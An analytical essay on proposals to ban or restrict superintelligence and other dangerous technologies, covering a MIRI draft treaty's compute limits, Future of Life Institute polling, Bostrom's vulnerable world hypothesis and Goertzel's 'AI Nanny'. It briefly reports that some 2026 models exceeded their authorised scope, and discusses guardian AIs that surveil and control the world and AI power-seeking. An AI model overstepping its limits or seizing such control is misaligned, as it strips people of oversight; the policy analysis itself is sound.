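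The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
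|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approved methods, access to code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | About a week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles | More than two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |

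The last column is there because another rule would require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Someone with a smaller, unmonitored set could train a minor model but would need years to reach the prohibited scale. Countries would have 120 days to find groups above this limit and move them into declared facilities.

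The upper limit is low. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models but not greatly improve them. Besides forbidding superintelligence, the treaty would therefore stop most progress in general-purpose AI at whatever level developers had reached when it took effect. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be fatal.

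The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and somebody could then train it in about a week on 16 chips without telling anyone. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reportedly cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed kept falling for long enough, advanced AI would become the kind of danger Joy described, one that requires little except knowledge.

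The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on faster AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. The treaty would allow and encourage research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The MIRI team says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but it thinks enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

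The draft does not treat self-modifying AI as a separate category. The compute limits would apply to an AI that retrained itself, but might not apply to one that only rewrote the software around an unchanged model. This gap is part of the wider difficulty of distinguishing superintelligence from AI tools.

The restrictions could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

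### Using the time to make people more intelligent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They would use the time gained by a ban to make people more intelligent, in the hope that more capable researchers could solve the alignment problem.

Prohibiting superintelligence while keeping AI tools makes sense if alignment leaves unusually little room for error. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might leave nobody to make a second attempt. Researchers would have to recognise a bad plan before trying it, and they cannot check an AI's goals by reading its weights. If today's researchers cannot reliably recognise bad plans, another twenty years may not be enough.

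AI companies plan instead to have AI do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early AGIs may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build. Making people more intelligent avoids this dilemma. An enhanced person would presumably have fairly ordinary human motives, so researchers would not have to align them first, and they could not be copied onto thousands of computers.

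Enhancement would be slow, though. If it relied on genetic selection, the first children would need more than twenty years to grow up and train as researchers, so the ban would have to last decades rather than five years. The plan also assumes that enhancement works and that enhanced people would not use their abilities to build the prohibited machine. If those assumptions hold, the plan gives a more specific reason to encourage intelligence-enhancing technology than the hope that wiser people will handle inventions better.

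### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The sentence does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

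The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, as well as five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They span American politics, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the American armed forces, Prince Harry and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti also signed. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

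The signatories describe the proposal differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Both readings fit the text, which may have helped it attract such varied support. But someone who agrees with Russell may not support a treaty that forbids most training of general-purpose AI for decades.

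The institute published a poll with the statement, based on a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that figure into 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

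The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not quite support this, because the 95% includes people who were undecided or preferred development through normal business processes. According to the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 16% were broadly content for companies to develop superhuman AI, and another 16% were ambiguous.

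The wording may also have influenced the answers, especially those of people who had never considered the subject. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. They also said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics fear extreme risks. Still, people who scored higher on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do were more worried. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

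A second poll, of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, found 69% in favour of a conditional prohibition. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 64%, because respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published with the poll results, addresses self-modifying AI more directly than the earlier statement. Its principles oppose designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

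### Whether a 5% chance is enough

If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the case for a ban is easy to make. Most experts are less certain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The MIRI team argues that even 10% is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

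The comparison is good evidence that society would not normally accept such a risk. It does not show that a long ban is the best response, because a ban may leave some of the risk in place and also does harm. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and a 20-year ban would reduce it to 1%. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save an expected 320 million lives. But about 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths, in addition to any that AI tools would prevent, a 20-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths, almost as many as the ban would save.

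The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only 5% of deaths beyond those that tools could prevent, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths and the ban would be clearly worthwhile. If the chance of extinction started at 25% and the ban reduced it to 5%, the ban would save an expected 1.6 billion lives. If nobody learned how to make superintelligence safer during those 20 years, the ban would only postpone the danger.

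Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that the first calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, whereas delay would leave those generations the chance to build superintelligence more safely. For anyone who gives much weight to future people, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs a long delay.

Russell's reading of the statement leads to another reply. The developer of a reactor or a medicine usually has to show that it is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. Under that rule, a credible 5% chance of killing everyone would be ample reason to refuse permission until somebody produced better evidence.

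Enforcement creates risks that are harder to dismiss. The draft treaty would let countries go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. An attack on a rival's data centre might start a war. If enforcing the ban added four percentage points to the chance of a comparable catastrophe, that would cancel the entire benefit in the first example. Someone who thought extinction 95% likely could accept that added risk, but someone who thought it 5% likely might not.

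Systems for monitoring chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They would limit abuse by giving the inspectors narrow powers, requiring transparency and involving several countries.

A 5% chance therefore supports a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, particularly if it can be enforced peacefully. It gives less support to freezing most general-purpose AI for decades. To justify such a freeze, one must also believe that alignment is very difficult, that a less restrictive limit would fail, or that future generations matter a great deal.

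### What tool AI might not provide

The other main objection is that tools may not be an adequate substitute. In the institute's 2025 poll, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The pollsters described this as AI that could, among other things, carry out original research from start to finish without human guidance. If cures depend on such autonomy, banning it would mean that people die of diseases that could have been cured.

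Human supervision limits how much time AI can save. If human decisions take up 20% of the time on a research project, the project can finish at most five times as fast, even if AI tools make everything else instantaneous. An autonomous system could remove that limit, but it would not shorten the wait to see what happens to patients, which takes up much of medical research. A fivefold gain would also be very large by historical standards, so Aguirre's claim that tools could provide most of the benefit is plausible for medicine. It is less convincing for work done entirely on computers, such as mathematics or software, where human supervision may be the main delay.

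Companies would be tempted to remove the supervisor for the same reason. If two firms sell similar tools, the one that lets its tool act without approval can offer faster and cheaper service. A tool could gradually become an autonomous agent this way without anyone deciding to build AGI. Aguirre's caps and strict liability are meant to prevent this, so his case for tool AI depends on enforcement as well as on what the tools can do.

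The two proposals would also leave people with different tools. Aguirre wants developers to build increasingly powerful tools, as long as people can control them. Under the MIRI draft, people would have older general-purpose models, small new ones and systems for particular applications. If those were not good enough, more people would want to evade the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they think the alternative is worse, but they would allow larger training runs for specific uses that officials consider safe.

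Prohibiting superintelligence might also cost people the defences against nanotechnology that Bostrom hoped it would help build. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence might instead invent advanced nanotechnology, perhaps of a kind that nobody could defend against. If they are right, the prohibition would also delay molecular assemblers. But if ordinary researchers eventually learned to build assemblers, people would have to defend themselves with only their tools and their own intelligence.

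## The case for an AI guardian that enforces the limits

A ban on molecular assemblers or self-modifying AI would have to work in every country for as long as anyone wanted to build them. Some supporters of such limits doubt that treaties, inspectors and courts could achieve this. They think it would require much stronger enforcement than any government can manage today, and some of them would have an AI do the enforcing.

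### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general argument for strong enforcement comes mainly from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

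His example of a black ball is a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard had discovered how to make one in 1933, he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the American government had then closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently.

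In the optimistic version of this history, people abandon the cities, police often raid homes, and the authorities may execute anyone they catch with glass or other forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. Even then, people could rediscover how to make one once they had rebuilt enough industry.

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have widely varying motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing under these conditions, people will eventually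 gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

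| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a hugely destructive weapon | Nuclear submarines become easy to track, so whoever strikes first can escape retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, plus policing if the acts are hard to see |
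| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment converts the planet into another form of matter | More caution before the first use, provided that others are cautious too |

Hidden risks are less fanciful than the example in the last row suggests. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, and certainly no more than 8. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Calculations during the Second World War that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were, fortunately, correct.

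A free-roaming assembler that anybody could make would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom also mentions atomically precise manufacturing and AI as possible sources of weapons that states would have strong reasons to use.

### What prevention would take

Bostrom finds the milder responses inadequate. Changing the order in which technologies arrive helps only briefly if attack remains easier than defence however advanced technology becomes. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction also has a limited effect, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number required could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each doubling (1 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on) equally likely. That range contains about 13 doublings, so cutting the number of willing attackers from 10,000 to 5,000 would prevent devastation in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom's rough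 estimate for halving the number is 5 or 10%.

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance would have to be strong enough to make every state take part. Some dangers would require both. If one engineered germ could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone else.

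Bostrom illustrates the policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the entire world for less than 1% of world GDP, though he does not predict that it will fall that far. For the 2019 population, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output when adjusted for price differences between countries but slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

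The necessary accuracy is more daunting than the cost. Suppose a new weapon let any one of Bostrom's one-in-a-million mass murderers, about 8,000 people worldwide, end civilisation. A system that caught 99.9% of them would miss eight. To have an even chance of catching them all, its chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 11,500. It would also have to avoid accusing too many innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even at that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000. The need for such accuracy is one reason to want a machine that is better than people at judging what someone is about to do.

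Governments might also have to build the system before they know which technology will require it. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to use it as a weapon the next, leaving only hours or days to respond. The Cold War gives little reason to expect quick cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Governments could build the surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom recognises that this would make oppression more likely. He does not say whether, overall, the benefits outweigh the dangers. In his example, people still decide what to do about a suspect.

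### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel had gone further in 2004, when he suspected that only an AGI could enforce the limits. He doubted that surveillance run by people would be enough, because hackers, terrorists and other rebels would develop countermeasures. He called this guardian, one of his six responses, a Singularity Steward. (The singularity is a predicted time when technology advances too fast for people to follow.) The Steward would try to keep human life roughly as it is, with improvements such as less disease and longer lives.

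The guardian would be a bit smarter than people, so that it could analyse surveillance data from the whole world and work out who was plotting. It would make itself smarter only in response to an outside threat, such as an alien invasion, and it could depend on people for its survival. Goertzel thought this AI would be much easier to build than one that keeps rewriting itself, since nobody knew how an AI's goals would change over many rounds of self-modification. He thought a specific rule, such as one against killing people, would probably not last through those changes.

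Research on the forbidden technologies would continue under what Goertzel called Cautious Developmentalism. The Steward and selected scientists would experiment very slowly, and could fundamentally change human life only if the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. Goertzel saw a political advantage in this, because more people would accept such a change if they could keep living as they do now. He imagined that, in the meantime, like-minded people would live as they chose in small city-states. The Steward would override their choices only to prevent threats to humanity's survival, though Goertzel conceded that this might include altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers.

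Goertzel wanted researchers to experiment with AI less capable than people to learn what happens to its goals when it modifies itself. He wanted them to present the results to the public before anyone decided whether to build the Steward.

### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) was more favourable to the idea, though Goertzel still called it odious. He thought government regulators were too slow to enforce Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, and he expected China and Russia to take advantage of an American halt rather than follow it. He chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

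The AI Nanny would have these features:

- general intelligence that exceeds people's by roughly as much as people's exceeds that of apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems worldwide
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose the actions it calculates will best achieve them

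Its programmed goals would require it to:

- avoid changing those goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
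- keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

The figure of 200 years is arbitrary. Researchers would use the time to work out how to build a superintelligence that people would welcome. Goertzel suggested restarting the Nanny for another couple of centuries if they had not succeeded by the end. He thought that if they succeeded after 20 years, people could happily wait for the other 180, although "within 200 years" seems to allow an earlier handover. His academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity for ever.

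### The five premises

Goertzel bases the argument for trying to build a Nanny on five premises, in this order:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, people will become less and less able to monitor its development worldwide and prevent radically dangerous events.
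4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
5. Permanent or very long-term limits on new technology are undesirable.

He describes the first four as empirical claims and the fifth as a value judgement. He thinks those four are all likely but not certain.

A government could accept that nobody can halt technology in general and still think a treaty could stop a few projects. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) argue in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that this may still require something like a guardian. A safe AI in one laboratory does not stop an unsafe AI in another, so somebody has to prevent dangerous AI everywhere. A United Nations agency could try, but they think it would need such swift and forceful powers that it would amount to a world government. They expect little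 support for that without a spectacular accident first. Opponents of an AI guardian who want an effective ban may therefore have to accept a similar concentration of power in human hands.

The economist Robin Hanson questions the claim that small groups can do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this trend for guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning for extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. He is right to ask for data, and Goertzel offers none. But the absence of a trend is only limited reassurance, because a single unexpected discovery could make mass destruction easy even if no trend came before it.

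The claim that people are losing the ability to monitor technology is hard to reconcile with one of Goertzel's replies to critics, where he says surveillance technology is advancing so fast that everyone may soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Both claims could be true if the number of cameras grows faster than people's ability to interpret the recordings. But then an AI that interprets recordings for human officials might be enough, without an army of robots or a mandate to run the world.

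### Whether a safe guardian is easier to build

The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe guardian would require solving most of the same problems as building a safe superintelligence. Its developers would still have to specify what it should do and make sure an AI smarter than themselves did it.

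Goertzel had argued before their chapter appeared that keeping an AI's goals stable is much easier if it does not modify itself. He rejects the idea that power would corrupt the Nanny, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, and an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to exchange them for selfish ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs that compete with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no competitors.

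Preventing self-modification removes one serious danger, that good goals will change over time, but it would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a correct one. If the Nanny decided that encryption threatened its ability to do its job, it would have a reason to suppress encryption and to seek whatever extra power that required, even without any competitors. Goertzel's safeguard is to instruct the Nanny to keep an open mind about misinterpretation, but he admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

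His confidence also depends on the AI's design. Goertzel expected the first advanced AGI to have explicit goals written by its designers. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers poorly understood its inner workings, as they might with an AI modelled closely on the human brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 are more like the brain model in this respect, because developers train them and cannot read their goals from their weights. In 2026, developers also found that some had exceeded their authorised scope. The fourth premise is therefore less convincing now than in 2011.

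### An exception to the policy

A policy that restricts dangerous AI would have to exempt the AI that enforces it. The Nanny, as far above people as people are above apes, would be a superintelligence by most definitions, so a treaty like the MIRI draft would forbid both the Nanny and the training needed to produce it.

The exemption also creates a dangerous period before the guardian is ready, because its developers would have to work out how to build an AGI while nothing yet existed to stop others from using the same methods. If a rival stole the design and removed the restrictions on self-modification, the project would have helped create the kind of self-modifying AGI it was meant to prevent.

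Another problem, according to Turchin and colleagues, is that using the first powerful AI to take over the world gives people a reason to turn AI into a weapon. One alternative in their survey is an international project to build a Nanny. Another is a network of many AIs that keep one another in balance and stop any rogue AI from taking over. A network would avoid relying on a single machine, but its members would have to stay roughly equal in strength, and the policy would have to exempt all of them.

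### Who would control the guardian

Goertzel admitted in 2004 that the most likely builder of a Steward was a power bloc pursuing its own interests. He saw two ways to get a better one. People could first make the world's culture and politics more rational and ethical, or a small group with good intentions could build one, perhaps within the United Nations or a national government. The small group would probably be quicker, but everyone else would have to trust it.

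The developers might secretly program the guardian to obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, because other people might suspect a secret password and torture them to get it. This is not very reassuring, because the same threat would give an honest team a reason to work in secret. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is better, though it would require the most powerful governments to cooperate more than they do today.

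Global control could do great harm even if its founders meant well. Bostrom points out that surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. If people with a harmful ideology took over a world government, they might never allow the political experiments that could reveal a better system. People under a bad national government can at least compare it with others and sometimes leave.

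*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The challenges it says might follow include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. New weapons would strengthen the case for a guardian, but a guardian could itself become an AI-enabled autocracy. The paper also argues that people cannot always delegate such challenges to future AI systems. They could hardly delegate the choice of a guardian's goals, because they would have to choose them before they had a guardian they could trust.

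A mistake might also be impossible to correct. Goertzel offers only "Oops" in answer to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts work, when nobody can undo it.

Whether to take that risk depends largely on how dangerous the world would be without a guardian. If uncontrolled technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe within 200 years is 87%. A guardian that removed this danger would be worth having even if it had a 30% chance of turning out disastrously. But if the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance over 200 years is only 18%, and the same guardian would be the greater danger. Nobody can yet estimate the yearly chance to within a factor of ten.

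## The case against restriction

People who oppose restriction would leave most of the dangerous technologies legal or lightly regulated, and rely on openness, competition and defence. They can accept that the technologies could do harm and still argue that restriction would eventually fail, and that before then it would cause deaths, concentrate power and give the lead to whichever country ignored it.

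### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Much pessimism about bans rests on an idea that Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If governments forbade work on molecular assemblers, chemistry and microscopy would still improve, until somebody reached the same capability by another route or the forbidden route took very little effort.

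Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would ever achieve it. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban could produce the second case, but nobody could confirm this by observation, because the conjecture sets no deadline. Even if a ban has held for 50 years, a believer can reply that somebody will break it later.

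Sandberg supports the conjecture with inventions that people imagined long before they could make them. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine lifted by a screw, and helicopters followed about four centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about genetic engineering for human health in 1923, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui has since edited human embryos without state oversight.

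The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and matter are limited, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. The idea that every possible machine will be built is therefore false if read literally, but Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting. He cares whether an advanced civilisation could achieve every significant capability that somebody wants, even if only one person wants it. He predicts that people will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, regardless of the law.

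His examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they all come from ideas that eventually succeeded, and ideas that nobody ever built are much harder to collect. The examples also show very long delays. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made his machine. It went unbuilt for about 170 years, even without a ban.

Supporters of restriction can therefore accept the conjecture and still want to delay a technology until a defence exists. They can also point out, as Bostrom does, that a society can obtain a capability without using it. A society might know how to build free-roaming assemblers and build none. The conjecture counts heavily against relying on a permanent ban if the technology is cheap, one release would be fatal and no defence is possible. For a ban that only has to last 20 years, it is more useful to ask how long past bans have held.

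### Whether delay kills people

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms lets regulators restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. More considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, so he puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He argues that they should judge risks by the available science rather than by popular fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and choose measures in proportion to how likely and how large the harm is.

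More's principle corrects a bias toward caution. Regulators are blamed for the visible deaths when they approve a harmful drug, but they hear little about the patients who die waiting when they delay a good one for a year. But the principle does not rule out restriction. Human extinction would be such an enormous harm that strict measures could be proportionate even to a small but credible chance of it.

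In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most careful version of the argument from lost lives. He thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people it could have saved would die during any delay. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would have the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Launching increases average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and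 the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. In practice, people could wait while researchers made the system safer, though some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. His formula gives these results:

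| Fall in risk each year | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, it is best to launch at once if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, and to wait only briefly if it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Binder (2021) used an earlier timing model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

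Bostrom's fuller models support some restraint on AI. He expects safety research to go fastest just after an AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. He would therefore move quickly towards AGI and be prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully deploying it. The pause should be longer if researchers keep finding danger in their tests. This resembles a conditional prohibition, except that it would begin much later than most campaigners want.

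He had given a very different answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered everyone who might ever live if people settled other star systems. By his conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that utilitarians who count future lives equally should put safety ahead of speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of all potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

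The two papers differ mainly because the later one counts only people who are already alive. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that finding the best date overall would mean considering important factors he had left out. This did not reassure critics such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the model, older people generally gain from an earlier launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

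Even someone who counts only existing people has a good reason to encourage milder technologies. Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine, without help from AGI, cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Medical research, including research with AI tools, could therefore make a long restriction on superintelligence much less harmful. Delaying assemblers would do even less harm if nanofactories could replace them.

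### Openness and concentrated power

Restrictions need someone to enforce them, and they usually exempt someone. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, distrust any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are saints. They worked on OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and change. More people can find errors in public code, and outside theorists can criticise a public design. A closed group may also fail to keep its work safe, since outsiders could seize it or a member could defect with it.

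Goertzel and Pitt admit that terrorists could copy open code and build something terrible. But they observe that knowledge about many dangerous technologies is already open and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members rarely have the skills to turn it into working machines. Nobody can say how far this protection extends, and Goertzel and Pitt describe their preference for openness as an intuition.

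Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, applied the argument to a plan in the book. Bostrom had described an international project to build safe superintelligence under very tight control, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated and only one monitored channel to the outside world. He suggested that all of humanity could sponsor the project even if it employed only one scientist. Goertzel thought the plan unlikely and unwise. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called such a restriction "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the chosen few.

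Goertzel wanted many AGIs in different places, built for different purposes, that would have to coordinate with one another, rather than one protected project. He guessed that this would prevent disasters better. He also thought AGI was more likely to protect people from terrorists with advanced weapons than to kill everyone, though he offered this only as his own estimate.

The same review again recommends a temporary AGI Nanny. Goertzel concedes that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", but one with compassionate ethics and no material scarcity. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his fear of elites, because a Nanny would hold more power than any group of isolated scientists. He suggests that something like it might emerge without central planning, from AI that helps ordinary people watch the authorities and one another. Nobody knows whether such a network could stop a determined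 group.

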